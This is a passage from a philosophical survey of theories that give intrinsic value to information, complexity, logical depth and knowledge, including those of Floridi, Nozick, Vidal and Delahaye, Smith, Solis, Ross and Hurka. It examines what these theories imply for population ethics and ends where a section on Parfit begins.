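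Respect for a thing also need not rest on its intrinsic value. A visitor who takes care not to break her host's keepsake is respecting the host, to whom it means something. Brey proposes rebuilding information ethics on this basis, so that inanimate things would deserve respect for their symbolic, practical or emotional value to persons, and perhaps to animals. Many things might then deserve no respect, though Brey leaves open whether everything could have some value of this kind.

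The two views differ on objects that nobody cares about. Floridi describes a boy who amuses himself by smashing the windscreens of old cars in a dump that nobody visits, full of things that nobody will ever want. Most people disapprove, and Floridi explains this by saying that the boy is pointlessly destroying things that deserve a little respect. On Brey's proposal, the boy owes the cars no respect, since they have no value to anyone. One might instead object that the game will spoil the boy's character, but Floridi replies that it need not. His reply addresses only later effects, however, and one can find it unattractive to enjoy pointless destruction without thinking that the cars are worth anything.

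Another of his examples avoids this difficulty by leaving the vandal out. Floridi imagines two worlds that are alike except that one has a unique database and the other has lost it. He judges the world with the database very slightly better, "just because it would be an ontologically richer place". This resembles Moore's test of imagining a thing alone, and some readers will share the judgement. But a database contains records that somebody collected for a purpose. Floridi's thesis requires the same judgement about two worlds that differ by one speck of dust, and there the intuition largely disappears. The example supports giving value to some objects that nobody uses, which is much less than he claims.

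### A value that other considerations can override

Floridi answers the objection that his theory is absurdly demanding by saying that a mere information object has only minimal value, which other moral considerations can override. He points out that environmentalists accept culling and do not think they must feed wild carnivores a vegetarian diet. Under information ethics, people should likewise respect things for their own sake if they can. He adds that since people are fallible, it is safer to include too much than too little.

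If the value things have as information always gave way to other concerns, it would make no difference to what anyone should do. Floridi replies that other concerns are sometimes absent, as with the unique database, and that they often favor the same action. Informational value can therefore still affect what people should do, but mostly in cases where little is at stake.

Brey raises the opposite objection, that the theory makes things too equal. If everything has value simply as an information object, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste, and we have some duty to help pieces of lint flourish. Floridi had already denied that he treats people as no more important than trees or files, arguing that one can bring in other values at other levels of abstraction. Brey anticipates this answer and objects that those values come from outside information ethics, which gives little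 guidance by itself.

Floridi gives a better reply in the 1999 paper, where he ranks things within the theory by their capacity to improve the infosphere. Responsible agents rank highest because only they can understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it. He counts fully intelligent robots and angels among them. This ranking separates people from toxic waste, but it brings back the problem with Mary, who can do nothing for the infosphere and so ranks close to an object. Floridi objected to Kant for making a person's standing depend on abilities she may lack. His own scale does much the same, though her standing never falls to zero.

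### What the theory implies about populations

Suppose one could add a person, a book or a rock to the world. All three have the same minimal value when considered only as information objects. On the 1999 scale of dignity they differ in degree, and the person ranks far above the other two. But Floridi also contrasts the attention due to a customer's data profile, which can be overridden, with an "absolute respect for human dignity". If "absolute" means that no number of rocks could outweigh one person, people are strongly superior to rocks, and the difference is one of kind. Floridi does not specify in his papers whether he means a difference of degree or of kind.

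They do not contain a usable rule for adding up either. The closest thing to one is Floridi's condition for an action that is good on balance,

action information − action entropy > 0.

Floridi does not say how to measure either quantity, and he strongly doubts that calculation can play more than a conceptual role in solving moral problems. He also declines to rank what different people do in different situations. In his example, keeping one's dignity in a Nazi prison camp is morally neither better nor worse than giving a stranger a lift on a rainy day, because both people have done their best to improve the infosphere.

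Adding up the value of information objects would require a way of counting them, and it is unclear whether there is one. Someone who splits a rock with a hammer destroys one information object and makes two. If each object counts equally, she has improved the world. A table is one object at one level of abstraction and a vast number of atoms at another, so the total depends on the level.

Brey also questions whether information objects exist independently of observers. We can read a tree's age from its rings only because we have the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year, and a Martian might have none of them. Floridi answers that reality ultimately consists of differences that exist whether or not anyone notices them. But Brey points out that things differ only by some criterion. Ethanol and methanol, for example, are different substances, but both are alcohols. If the criterion comes from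 us, the number of objects depends on us too, as does any total based on that number.

The case of the two worlds does support the modest rule that a world is better than another if it contains everything the other contains and something more. Floridi does not apply this rule to people. If we do, adding a person improves the world whenever nobody else is affected, even if her life is barely worth living. That amounts to accepting the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox. The second step redistributes welfare among people who exist in both worlds. Information ethics has no measure of welfare with which to judge that step, so it neither implies nor rules out the Repugnant Conclusion.

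Lives of unrelieved misery are even harder for Floridi's theory to handle. On the total view, the world would be better without such a life. Floridi holds that no object can be worse than worthless, and that evil exists only in processes that damage things. On his view, a person in constant agony is therefore a good addition to the world, and only what happens to her is bad. He never explains how to weigh the good against the bad, so we cannot tell from his theory whether it would have been better if she had never existed.

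Floridi's view is also unclear about people who will never exist. He gives every information object an initial right to exist, and he counts anything logically possible as an information object. He lists actual existence among the features that make the infosphere flourish, and absence as the corresponding form of entropy. Taken literally, this means that every possible child whom nobody conceives is a small loss. Floridi does not draw that conclusion, and he does not say whether a couple have any moral reason to have a child.

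Floridi only hints at how he would value duplicates. Under the 1999 version of Law 3, people should increase the quantity, quality and variety of information, and a duplicate of an existing person would add to the quantity but not the variety. He also lists redundancy as a form of entropy, and he calls it silly to think that destroying an old copy of a database is a crime in itself. Copies therefore seem to count for little. But he doesn't say how much variety is worth compared with numbers of people, so we can't rank Crowd against Library. His view does clearly imply that Clockwork is better than nothing, but it implies the same about a heap of gravel.

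### Functional information as a value

Keas and Gould (2026), in *Life’s Complex Specified Information Is a Kind of Value*, published in *Zygon*, restrict the value of information to arrangements that are improbable, meet an independent requirement and thereby perform a function. Every hand of five cards is equally improbable, but only a few match the description "royal flush". A lump of granite does not qualify because its arrangement, though improbable, meets no requirement. A crystal has a definite structure but is too simple. A gene qualifies because its sequence is improbable and codes for a working protein. So do aeroplanes, paragraphs, and the laws and constants of a universe that permits life.

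Philosophers traditionally recognise epistemic, moral and aesthetic value. Keas and Gould add functional information as a fourth kind, because they think it shares three features with the others. It comes in degrees, it is rare, and it sets a standard of correctness, as when a diseased heart fails to pump blood as it should. By rarity they mean that few conceivable arrangements would work, however many working ones exist. A billion copies of a bacterium are each as rare in this sense as the original, so copying need not reduce their value. They also hold that life is valuable at least partly because it embodies functional information, and not the other way round.

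The weak point is the step from function to value. A heart that does not pump is a bad heart, but whether it is good that hearts exist is a separate question. The smallpox virus, for example, has finely tuned parts that do their job extremely well. Keas and Gould themselves quote the philosopher Wayne Christensen's observation that what ancestral hearts did cannot show that it is bad if a heart today fails. They turn to theories that derive norms from how an organism maintains itself. Such theories may explain why heart failure is bad for the organism, but not why the organism makes the world better.

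Proponents of intelligent design also use the term "complex specified information", and infer from such information that a mind produced it. Keas and Gould say they use the term only to evaluate things, and that they make no claims about origins and don't criticize evolutionary mechanisms. Value can in principle be separated from origin, since an eye could have the same value whether it evolved or was designed. But Keas and Gould still define complexity by how hard it would be for a chance process to produce the arrangement, and that depends on the process. An eye is extremely improbable if its molecules come together at random, but much less so if natural selection can build it in small steps. To keep the eye's value independent of its origin, they would have to rely only on how few of the conceivable arrangements work.

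## The view that organised complexity has intrinsic value

On Floridi's theory, even a heap of gravel has value. An older, more selective view is that value lies in unity among diverse parts. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in the *Monadology* (1714) that the world combines as much variety as possible with the greatest possible order, and that this makes it as perfect as possible. He required both, which rules out a string of a million zeros, because it has no variety, as well as the results of a million coin tosses, because they have no order.

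### Nozick's degrees of organic unity

Robert Nozick built a general theory of value on this idea in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He proposed that a thing has value to the extent that it unites diverse material, and called this its degree of organic unity. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) reconstructs his argument as an inference to the best explanation. People admire paintings that bring many colours, forms and themes together. They prefer Newton's theory to Kepler's because it explains more kinds of fact. They value human beings above worms, and a human body unites a wider variety of parts. Organic unity would explain all three judgements, so it is probably the basis of most value. Nozick allows that other things, such as pleasure, may be valuable too.

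Nozick's claim about organic unity concerns what makes anything valuable in the first place, whereas Moore's principle of organic unities, despite the similar name, concerns how the value of a whole relates to that of its parts. *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* distinguishes a version of Moore's principle in which the parts keep their value and the whole adds some of its own from one in which the parts change their value when they enter the whole.

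His evidence for the rankings is thin. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he cites a few sources in his footnotes but does not survey the fields or answer contrary views. He also never defines organic unity precisely, because he thinks it takes different forms in different domains. In a body it consists of cells cooperating to survive, and in a person's life, of beliefs and desires that fit into a coherent plan. This lets the theory cover many kinds of things, including ecosystems and species, to which *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* applies it. But it leaves no common scale for comparing a symphony with a dog.

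The theory seems to rank people, since some lives unite more diverse elements than others. Philosophical Disquisitions finds that implication abhorrent and is unsure how to respond to it. By 2001, Nozick had moved on to an account of ethics based on evolution. When asked in *An Interview with Robert Nozick* (Sanchez 2001) whether the change was as drastic as it seemed, he began by saying that it is hard to make progress on philosophical topics.

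### Why Vidal and Delahaye choose logical depth

Vidal and Delahaye replace Nozick's loose notion with an exact quantity. They want an ethics that any agent could adopt, including robots and extraterrestrials, and that assigns a value to any physical object. They point out that we cannot use a purely human-centred ethics to judge whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly discovered planet full of life. We could use an ethics of animal welfare, but only if some of that life can feel.

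They first reject measures of complexity based on energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the energy flowing through a system per unit of mass. A modern microprocessor can do about a million times as much computing with the same energy as one from forty years ago, but Chaisson's measure doesn't capture this improvement. It also gives a painting no complexity, because no energy flows through it. Counting the energy used to make a thing is no better, since an aluminium ingot is very simple but takes a great deal of energy to produce.

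Logical depth, the running time of an object's shortest program, avoids these problems. Vidal and Delahaye see two further merits in it. Using the shortest program reflects science's preference for simple explanations, and measuring how long that program runs gives more value to things that would be harder to rebuild.

But the difficulty of rebuilding something is a reason to take care of it only if it is already good. A blood feud between two clans may have taken three centuries to become so intricate, but nobody thinks this is a reason to continue it.

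The rest of Vidal and Delahaye's case resembles Nozick's. Living things, works of art and scientific theories are all deep, and people already value them. They admit that tastes do not always follow depth, since many readers prefer an airport novel to the work of a Nobel laureate. But they reply that someone with that preference might still save the laureate's book if she had to destroy the last copy of one or the other. If she did, it might be because she expects others to learn more from it or enjoy it more deeply.

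In their theory, happiness matters only as a means, and complexity is the primary value. They observe that pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive, and that happy people build up themselves, their relationships and their surroundings.

### Three imperatives

Vidal and Delahaye derive three imperatives: preserve organised complexity, augment it, and recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. Preservation covers species, monuments and data, though sometimes it is enough to preserve a thing's function. People do not miss vacuum-tube computers, for example, because other machines now do the same work. Augmentation has to build on what already exists, because logical depth cannot grow quickly.

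The recursive imperative covers means, and means to those means. A mathematician who proves a theorem creates complexity. Writing a book about the theorem makes it less likely to vanish, founding a library protects the book, and supporting a government that funds libraries through taxes protects the library. A library's alarm system has little complexity of its own but still deserves support under this imperative. Its value is extrinsic, like that of a stable climate or a supply of energy.

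The imperatives can conflict, and Vidal and Delahaye do not assign them weights. They consider a murderer, who is as complex as any other human being but endangers other people. They answer that society should try to preserve both his complexity and its own. Prison may achieve that, but sometimes only one of two things can be kept, as when a city has to demolish an old quarter to build a university.

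They also suggest that a utilitarian might maximise organised complexity instead of happiness. Vidal and Heylighen have since objected, in *Ethics and Complexity*, that consequentialism tells people to maximise some overall criterion of goodness, which only works if the criterion is clear and unchanging and consequences are predictable. This objection applies to maximising depth as much as to maximising happiness.

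### Five ways of adding up

To decide how complexity should be distributed, Vidal and Delahaye divide the universe into components, such as people, countries or galaxies. They list five quantities that one might maximise:

- **Global:** the depth of all the components taken together as a single object.
- **Additive:** the sum of the depths of the separate components.
- **Egalitarian:** the depth of the shallowest component.
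- **Elitist:** the depth of the deepest component.
- **Nashian:** the product of all the depths, a rule that takes its name from the mathematician John Nash.

They do not choose between these rules, because they see arguments for each and think every theory with a measurable good faces the same choice. Each rule gives a population axiology in which depth replaces welfare.

Suppose a world has four components with depths 100, 100, 60 and 10, the second is an exact copy of the first, and the depths of unrelated things add. The copy contributes almost nothing, so the whole has a depth of about 170. Someone can either raise the shallowest component from 10 to 30 or raise one of the two identical components from 100 to 140, but not both. The improved component would still contain everything in the other, so the other would still add almost nothing. The table compares both projects with deleting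 the copy.

| Rule | At the start | Raising the 10 to 30 | Building one copy up to 140 | Deleting the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 170 | 190 | 210 | 170 |
| Additive | 270 | 290 | 310 | 170 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Elitist | 100 | 100 | 140 | 100 |
| Nashian | 6 million | 18 million | 8.4 million | 60,000 |

The global, additive and elitist rules favour building up the copy, while the egalitarian and Nashian rules favour improving the shallowest component. Vidal and Delahaye associate the additive rule with distributing complexity evenly, but a sum does not depend on who receives a gain. Here the additive rule favours building up the copy, even though this widens the gap, because it adds 40 and improving the shallowest component adds only 20.

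Deleting the copy destroys no value under the global rule. Vidal and Delahaye accept that destroying a few redundant copies may not be so bad, though they add that spare copies can help people create new things. But if the components are people, the rule implies that killing one of two identical people does no harm in itself.

The egalitarian rule has a worse result. Deleting the component of depth 10 raises the minimum to 60, so under the rule, eliminating the simplest person would be an improvement. One could avoid this by dividing the universe into fixed regions, so that destroying something leaves a nearly empty region with hardly any depth. But then the shallowest region will always be a near-vacuum, so nothing anyone does on Earth will change the score.

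The additive rule leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion. If a pebble has even a little depth, enough identical pebbles would be better than any given civilisation. On the elitist rule, a new person makes no difference unless she is deeper than everything else in the universe. This rule violates separability, because one sufficiently deep object in a distant galaxy would make it pointless to build up the copy.

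The Nashian rule cannot sensibly compare worlds with different numbers of components, because the result can depend on the unit used to measure depth. In the table, deleting the copy divides the product by 100. But if one measures depth in units 200 times as large, the four depths become 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, and deleting the copy doubles the product.

The choice of components matters too. If the two copies are in one country and the other two things are in another, the countries have depths of 100 and 70, which add up to 170. If each country instead has one copy and one of the other things, their depths are 160 and 110, which add up to 270. Welfarists must also choose between sums, averages and minimums, as Vidal and Delahaye rightly say, but they have a natural unit to add up because welfare belongs to individuals, whereas depth belongs to people, families, cities and planets alike.

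Zenil (2018), who has worked with Delahaye on estimating depth, asks in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches* whether depth could guide a decision about having children. A new person may increase the world's depth, but two people do not have twice the depth of one, because they share so much of their structure. A growing population may also exhaust the resources that complexity depends on. Zenil concludes that the theory does not seem to answer the question and may lead to inaction.

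### Geniuses, strangers and the last copy of a book

Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that a strict application of their theory seems to give a genius more value than an average person. They answer that people generally regard all human lives as equally valuable, and that equal rights are most compatible with democracy and hence with "global social efficiency". This is a reason for a society to grant equal rights, but it does not show that people have equal value. It also does not help someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers and whose choice will have no political effect.

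How much the difference matters depends on the rule for adding up. Suppose that everyone shares a human biology of depth 1,000, that an ordinary person's life adds 10, and that a genius's life adds 20. On the additive rule, the genius counts for 1,020 and the ordinary person for 1,010, a difference of about one per cent. On the global rule, the shared biology remains in the total as long as other people survive, so the genius's death reduces the total by 20 and the ordinary person's by 10. The genius therefore counts for twice as much.

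Vidal and Delahaye welcome a similar result for endangered species. They think a member of a species with only a few survivors deserves more care than a member of a species with millions. But there are more than eight billion humans, so on the global rule the last breeding pair of a rare snail could easily matter more than any two humans.

The same difficulty arises when someone can save either a stranger or the last copy of a great book from a fire. Vidal and Delahaye hold that burning the last copy of a book is worse than burning one of a hundred, and that killing a person is bad because a person's depth is very high. They do not discuss a choice between a person and a book. The global rule could well favour saving the book, because the stranger's death would remove only what is distinctive about her, while the book may contain decades of a great mind's work that exists nowhere else.

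The additive rule probably favours the stranger, because it counts her biology in full. This is uncertain because nobody has settled how much history counts towards the book's depth. Vidal and Delahaye leave open whether a person's computational history begins at birth, with her parents, with the origin of life or with the origin of the universe. If a book's depth includes the history of its author and of the civilisation that educated her, the book may be deeper than the author was. The recursive imperative favours saving the stranger if she is likely to create or protect something complex, but it may not favour her if she is ninety and has no such plans.

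### Suffering and pointless computation

Depth is measured as running time, which is never negative, so no life can be worse than nothing on a theory that measures value by depth alone. Vidal and Delahaye condemn hurting people because it makes them less effective or damages their structural richness. Much suffering has these effects, but one can imagine a being whose torments are varied and intricately structured, and who remembers all of them and suffers no lasting damage. Its experience has more depth than a contented afternoon, and is therefore more valuable on this theory. The theory also implies that giving the being a painkiller would make the world worse, because it would replace an intricate experience with a simple one.

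Vidal and Delahaye have no reply to this case, but they do discuss dictatorship. They accept that people should prefer totalitarian societies if these were better than democracies at preserving and creating complexity. They think democracies do this better, because they are more favourable to diversity, art and science. That may be right, but the objection to tyranny then depends on how much complexity tyrannies preserve and create, and ignores the suffering of their victims.

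Zenil complains that the theory gives little guidance on whether to torture an animal or kill a neighbour, since either act might or might not increase the world's depth. Someone who values complexity can avoid such results by adding welfare as a second intrinsic good, or by counting complexity only in things that are good for some other reason, but complexity is then no longer the whole foundation of ethics.

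The digital currency Bitcoin provides a good example of long computation with little point, though Vidal and Delahaye cite it with approval. Bitcoin keeps a public ledger of payments in a chain of blocks. To add a block, computers compete to find a number that, together with the block's other contents, makes a scrambling function called SHA-256 produce an output beginning with many zeros. The only practical method is to try an enormous number of candidates one by one. Vidal and Delahaye point out that this work makes the ledger nearly impossible to forge, and they treat it as a practical link between logical depth and intrinsic value.

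The ledger is deep, provided that SHA-256 has no shortcut. A program that prints it quickly must contain the winning numbers. A shorter program could leave out part of that information and recover it by repeating the search, but this would take an enormous number of steps. Yet nearly all of the search consists of rejecting meaningless numbers. Zenil objects that the search consumes electricity and natural resources and raises the world's depth without any evident benefit. Secure payments are arguably a benefit, but a machine in a desert could run the same search on blocks that record no payments, and its ledger would be just as deep.

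When Vidal and Delahaye discuss science, they say that the effort behind a theory must be "well-formed and well-informed". This condition might exclude the machine in the desert, but it is not part of the definition of logical depth. They could also object that the electricity might have built something deeper. If so, the search would be a poor use of it, but the finished ledger would still have great intrinsic value.

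Vidal and Delahaye's view of prime number tables suggests that they care about something besides depth. They think it made sense to keep the large tables that people built in the nineteenth century, but that it makes sense to delete such tables now that computers can regenerate them quickly. Computers made the tables easier to replace but did not change their depth, which is a mathematical fact about them.

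Zenil adds that defenders of the theory can answer almost any counterexample by claiming that depth will increase in some unforeseen way, which he compares to a religious appeal to an unseen plan. He also warns that humans might become irrelevant if something else could produce depth more efficiently.

### Smith's manifest complexity

The philosopher Kelly Smith connects value with complexity in a way that gives human beings a more secure claim to value. In *Manifest Complexity* (2014), he looks for an ethics that could apply to life beyond Earth. He starts from the traditional view that only rational beings have full intrinsic value, because only they can formulate and understand moral rules. He then argues that reason evolves together with culture and a flexible social life.

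Smith's evidence comes from animals on Earth. Species with larger brains for their body size tend to be more social, and the best problem-solvers, such as primates and crows, tend to live in groups. Dolphins' brains grew much larger at about the time they became social. Octopuses are clever and apparently solitary, but recent work suggests they can recognise one another. Smith concludes that the combination of sociality, reason and culture is the mark of intrinsic value.

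Smith looks to complexity for a deeper reason to value this combination. Aristotle held that all human actions ultimately aim at happiness. Smith suggests that all life may similarly have a single goal, the production of ever greater complexity. Life became far more diverse after complex cells, multicellular bodies, societies and language appeared, and science makes still more diversity possible. Beings with reason and culture may therefore be the best means of reaching life's goal.

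Smith calls this idea "highly speculative", and it has two problems. First, a trend towards complexity need not be a goal, just as rivers flow into the sea without having the goal of filling it. Second, if rational beings matter because they are the best means of producing complexity, their value is instrumental, but Smith wants to show that it is intrinsic.

He has another argument, which does not depend on complexity. Following Kant, he looks for principles that every rational creature must accept. He expects any species capable of ethics to have evolved as ours did and therefore to agree that beings like itself come first. He considers such agreement the closest ethics can come to objectivity. But each species would be judging in its own favour, and his evidence about how such species evolve comes only from Earth.

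On Smith's view, all beings with advanced forms of the three traits are equals. Dogs and other animals that can take part in our societies have a lesser kind of intrinsic value, and killing one might be obligatory if it significantly advanced science. Microbes, plants and non-living things have only instrumental value. Smith points out that the bacteria in his bathroom have as much potential to evolve into philosophers over hundreds of millions of years as bacteria on Mars do. Randolph and McKay (2011), in *Protecting and Expanding the Richness and Diversity of Life*, propose an ethic for space exploration centred on life in general.

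Smith's theory ranks the stranger above the book and treats the genius as the ordinary person's equal. It gives Clockwork no value unless somebody can use it. But the equality comes from species membership, not from complexity. Smith protects even people with limited rational capacity on this basis, and argues that no group can last long if it abandons members who are not currently productive. That argument, like Vidal and Delahaye's appeal to democracy, supports a social rule more than a claim about what people are worth. Smith also holds that moral value belongs first to groups and only indirectly to individuals. He does not discuss whether a larger population of rational beings is better than a smaller one.

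### Complex-information ethics

The physician Ken Solis agrees with Vidal and Delahaye that complexity has intrinsic value, but he rejects logical depth as the test of complexity. His *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* (2022), published in the *Journal of Big History*, identifies complex systems by several features. Their parts interact without central control, energy flows through them, and their structure lies between rigid order and randomness. They organise and regulate themselves, and the whole behaves in ways nobody could predict from the parts. Solis reports that most experts also expect a complex system to adapt to its surroundings, or at least distinguish adaptive systems from non-adaptive ones. These criteria include pandas, rainforests and human societies but exclude novels, symphonies and microprocessors.

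A familiar problem with depth is that it is uncomputable. Solis also objects that a microprocessor counts as complex on this measure only if one includes the information in its makers, and including that information would make the microprocessor deeper than the people who designed it.

He thinks artefacts have only instrumental value, because they mean something to people, are rare or provide new knowledge. On this view, the stranger in the fire has intrinsic value and the book does not. To support the distinction, he imagines showing a prize-winning novel to an extraterrestrial who knows nothing of human culture, and expects it to see only paper with ink marks. But an intelligent visitor might well notice that the marks are neither repetitive nor random and infer a long history behind them, as Bennett did with the pull-tab of a beer can.

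Solis argues that complex systems are good in themselves because without them there would be no moral agents, and hence no ethics. This again shows only that complex systems are necessary for something else. Moral agents also need atoms and the sun, which Solis excludes from moral concern because people cannot significantly affect them. That explains why nobody has duties towards the sun, but it doesn't show whether the sun is good.

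Solis deals more carefully with harmful complexity than Vidal and Delahaye. In his theory, people should perpetuate and enhance a complex system only if it is "net positive". A system may fail this condition if it harms other valuable things deliberately or needlessly, or if it is a simple organism that substantially harms more complex ones. He puts mosquitoes, smallpox and the plague bacterium in the second group because of the misery they cause.

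Solis also describes suffering, disease and war as failures of the relationships within a complex system, and points out that a system's parts can be disordered in far more ways than they can be ordered. This account fits a fever, but not torments that are intricately organised and contain no disorder. To call such torments bad, he would have to count the misery itself as bad, as he appears to do with smallpox, and misery is a matter of welfare.

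## Knowledge and the best achievements as goods in themselves

Many philosophers think that understanding is good in itself, though they see nothing good in a pointless ledger or an intricate torment. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) claimed that people, on reflection, think an intelligent understanding of the world is at least as good as pleasure. He asked readers to imagine two worlds with the same amounts of virtue and pleasure, and with pleasure going to the virtuous to the same extent. The only difference is that people in one world understand the nature and laws of the universe far better. Ross thought nobody could doubt that the world with more understanding was better.

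Moore's richer world differed from the poorer one in knowledge, love, beauty and pleasure, whereas Ross's two worlds differ only in knowledge. A hedonist can object that Ross's worlds are hard to imagine properly. Understanding leads to medicines and warm houses, so readers may be crediting the first world with extra pleasure without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* describes the same dispute over a companion case, in which the worlds differ in virtue. Ross replied that more disease could cancel out the extra pleasure that virtuous people produce, and a hedonist could answer that virtuous people are more likely to find a cure. The knowledge case is easier to protect from this objection, because we can suppose that the extra understanding concerns galaxies too distant to affect anyone, and that people enjoy it no more than those in the other world enjoy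 playing cards. The first world still seems better, though perhaps less obviously than Ross thought.

Ross ranked knowledge above pleasure, and virtue infinitely above both, but his comparison of two worlds with equal pleasure does not show how much pleasure the extra understanding in one of them is worth. He also held pleasure equal, not welfare, so welfarists who count understanding as part of a good life can agree that the world with more of it is better.

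### The unread library

"Knowledge is good in itself" can mean any of these:

- **Knowledge as welfare:** knowing something makes the knower's own life better.
- **Knowledge as an impersonal good:** knowledge makes the world better whoever has it, even if it doesn't make the knower's life better.
- **Stored knowledge as a good:** true and meaningful records make the world better even if nobody ever reads them.

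Suppose a mathematician spends thirty lonely years proving a theorem that affects nobody else, and her life would have gone better had she become a gardener, even if knowing the theorem counts as part of her welfare. If knowledge matters only as part of welfare, it would have been better if nobody had proved the theorem, but if knowledge is also an impersonal good, the world may be better for her sacrifice. Ross held that a piece of knowledge is equally good in oneself and in another person, which fits the view that knowledge is an impersonal good. His comparison of two worlds does not establish that view, because welfare can explain the same verdict.

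To test the claim about stored knowledge, suppose that everyone in Library dies and their archive survives on a planet that nobody will ever visit. Is the universe better than it would be if the same ink formed random blots on the pages? The archive contains semantic information. The philosopher Karl Popper would say it also contains knowledge, because somebody could in principle understand the books, even if nobody ever does. But he was arguing about whether such knowledge exists, not whether it is good.

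According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross repeatedly insisted that only states of mind have value, so he would give the archive none. Thomas Hurka reaches the same result without that principle. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, holds that knowledge requires a mind whose beliefs match the world, and an archive has no beliefs. Hurka (2024), in a lecture at Oxford, adds that a belief has the full value of knowledge only if its truth helps to explain its justification, or the reverse. A lucky guess is therefore worth less than knowledge.

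One might object that a mathematician in dreamless sleep still knows her theorems, although she is no more aware of them than a book is. But she will understand them when she wakes. If she were in a permanent coma with her memory intact, it would be much less clear that her knowledge still made the world better, and her case would be close to the archive's.

Most people would still hesitate to burn the archive. Some of that reluctance probably comes from imagining that a visitor might still turn up, and some from respect for the people who made it. On Hurka's account, achievement is the practical counterpart of knowledge, because it consists in making the world match one's goal. The archive's survival completes its makers' achievement if they wanted it to outlast them, but they failed if they wanted readers. Two identical archives can therefore differ in value because their makers had different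 aims, which suggests that the value is not in the stored information. If the wind had arranged pebbles into the same texts, there would be no achievement, and the case for preserving the pebbles would be much weaker. Achievement is also a problem for Ross's view, since writing a book or raising a child is more than a state of mind.

### Monod's ethic of knowledge

The French biologist Jacques Monod made one of the strongest claims for knowledge in his 1967 inaugural lecture at the Collège de France. He proposed an *ethic of knowledge* in which the highest good is objective knowledge, not human happiness, power or comfort. This ethic respects human beings as the bearers of knowledge but places knowledge above them.

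In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), Monod started from scientists' refusal to explain nature by purposes. They cannot prove that this refusal is right, because they need it before they can count anything as scientific proof. Monod concluded that they choose it freely, and that this choice is ethical and commits them to knowledge as a value.

The argument shows at most that people who do science must accept certain rules while doing it. A chess player also accepts rules she can't prove, but she doesn't have to think chess is the highest good. Monod's ranking also seems to favour an experiment that harmed unwilling people if it produced enough knowledge and did not hinder later research. Ross's two worlds don't support a ranking that strong.

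### Why counting grains of sand is worth so little

If all knowledge is good, someone who counts the grains of sand on one beach after another seems to make the world better with every count. Ross answered that knowledge of general principles is worth more than knowledge of isolated facts, and that the more a principle explains, the more knowledge of it is worth.

Hurka turned this idea into a measure in *Perfectionism* (1993). Perfectionism is the view that certain human excellences, such as knowledge and achievement, are good whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. Hurka bases their value on human rationality, so he wants to measure the quality of a belief by its form, without judging its subject. One measure is the belief's extent, which is how much space and time and how many objects it covers. The other is its position in a hierarchy of explanations, which depends on how many of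 the person's other beliefs it explains.

A simple way to score the hierarchy is to give each belief one point for itself and one for every other belief it explains. Suppose an astronomer knows the law of gravitation and uses it to explain two narrower laws, one of planetary orbits and one of tides. Each of these explains two observations. The law of gravitation explains all six of her other beliefs and scores 7, the narrower laws score 3 each, and the four observations score 1 each, so her total is 17. Someone who counts the grains on seven beaches also has seven true beliefs, but none of them explains another, so his total is 7. Scoring for extent would widen the gap, because the law of gravitation covers all bodies at all times, while each count covers one beach on one day.

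This explains why a theory is worth more than a list. But the belief that a beach has five million grains also implies millions of other truths, such as that it has more than one grain and more than two. The measure must not award a point for each of these, so it has to distinguish what a belief explains from what it merely implies. Trivial facts also keep some value, so the counter can raise his total to 18 and overtake the astronomer by counting eleven more beaches. Anyone who thinks that counting any number of beaches could never match knowing the law of gravitation needs to add that explanatory knowledge is superior to trivia, and then faces the difficulties that claims of superiority bring.

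Hurka applies the same structure to achievement. The best goals extend over long periods and many people, and reaching them requires achieving many smaller goals. Founding a democracy and carrying out a plan for one's whole life both score well. The measure partly resembles Nozick's organic unity, but here the unity has to be in what a person understands or does, so an intricate rock formation has no value on this measure.

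### Whether a second knower adds anything

Hurka's measure scores one person's knowledge, so comparing populations also requires a way to combine different people's scores. The simplest is to add them, which means the second person to learn a theorem adds as much to the total as the first. Suppose each of the hundred billion people in Crowd has a score of 17 and each of the one billion people in Library has a score of 1,000. The total is then 1.7 trillion for Crowd and 1 trillion for Library. By this method, Crowd is better in respect of knowledge, even though its people all know much the same few things.

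Adding up knowledge across people therefore leads to its own version of the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of great scholars, some much larger population of people who each know a handful of facts would contain more knowledge. A variable value view, such as Hurka's, would be one way to limit this.

Thomas Nagel suggested a different way of counting, in which understanding counts once for the whole species. Hurka (2024), in another of his Oxford lectures, quotes him as saying that many people think the "mere existence of such understanding somewhere in the species" is worth substantial sacrifices. Once someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, humanity has proved it, and a second person's proof does not count again. Hurka agrees that this way of counting suits knowledge and achievement better than pleasure. It would be odd to care that someone had once enjoyed a particular intense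 pleasure but not care whether anyone else did.

On Nagel's view, Library can easily be better than Crowd, because it contains more discoveries. Population size matters only as a means. As Hurka points out, one person can rarely know something difficult without a community of researchers, and different researchers can know different things, so in practice the view supports employing many researchers. But it gives no value to teaching. If only one scholar understands physics, the world contains as much value from knowledge of physics as it would if everyone understood it.

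Hurka regards the total good in everyone's lives as the main concern of perfectionism, and Nagel's concern as an optional addition with some weight. The balance between the two depends on the size of the population. Suppose the first person to understand a theorem contributes a million points and each later person contributes one. In a village of a thousand, the first person's contribution is far larger than everyone else's combined, but if eight billion people understand the theorem, the later ones together contribute about 8,000 times as much as the first. In a very large population, this mixed view therefore gives almost the same result as adding up the good in everyone's lives.

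Nagel's view also violates separability, because the value of a new proof depends on whether anyone had already found it, however long ago or far away. Limiting the view to one species would make an extraterrestrial's proof irrelevant, but it is unclear why species is the right group. Hurka mentions a variant on which it matters that each nation or community has some unique achievement. Dividing one nation into two could then double the number of achievements worth having.

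### Parfit and the best things in life

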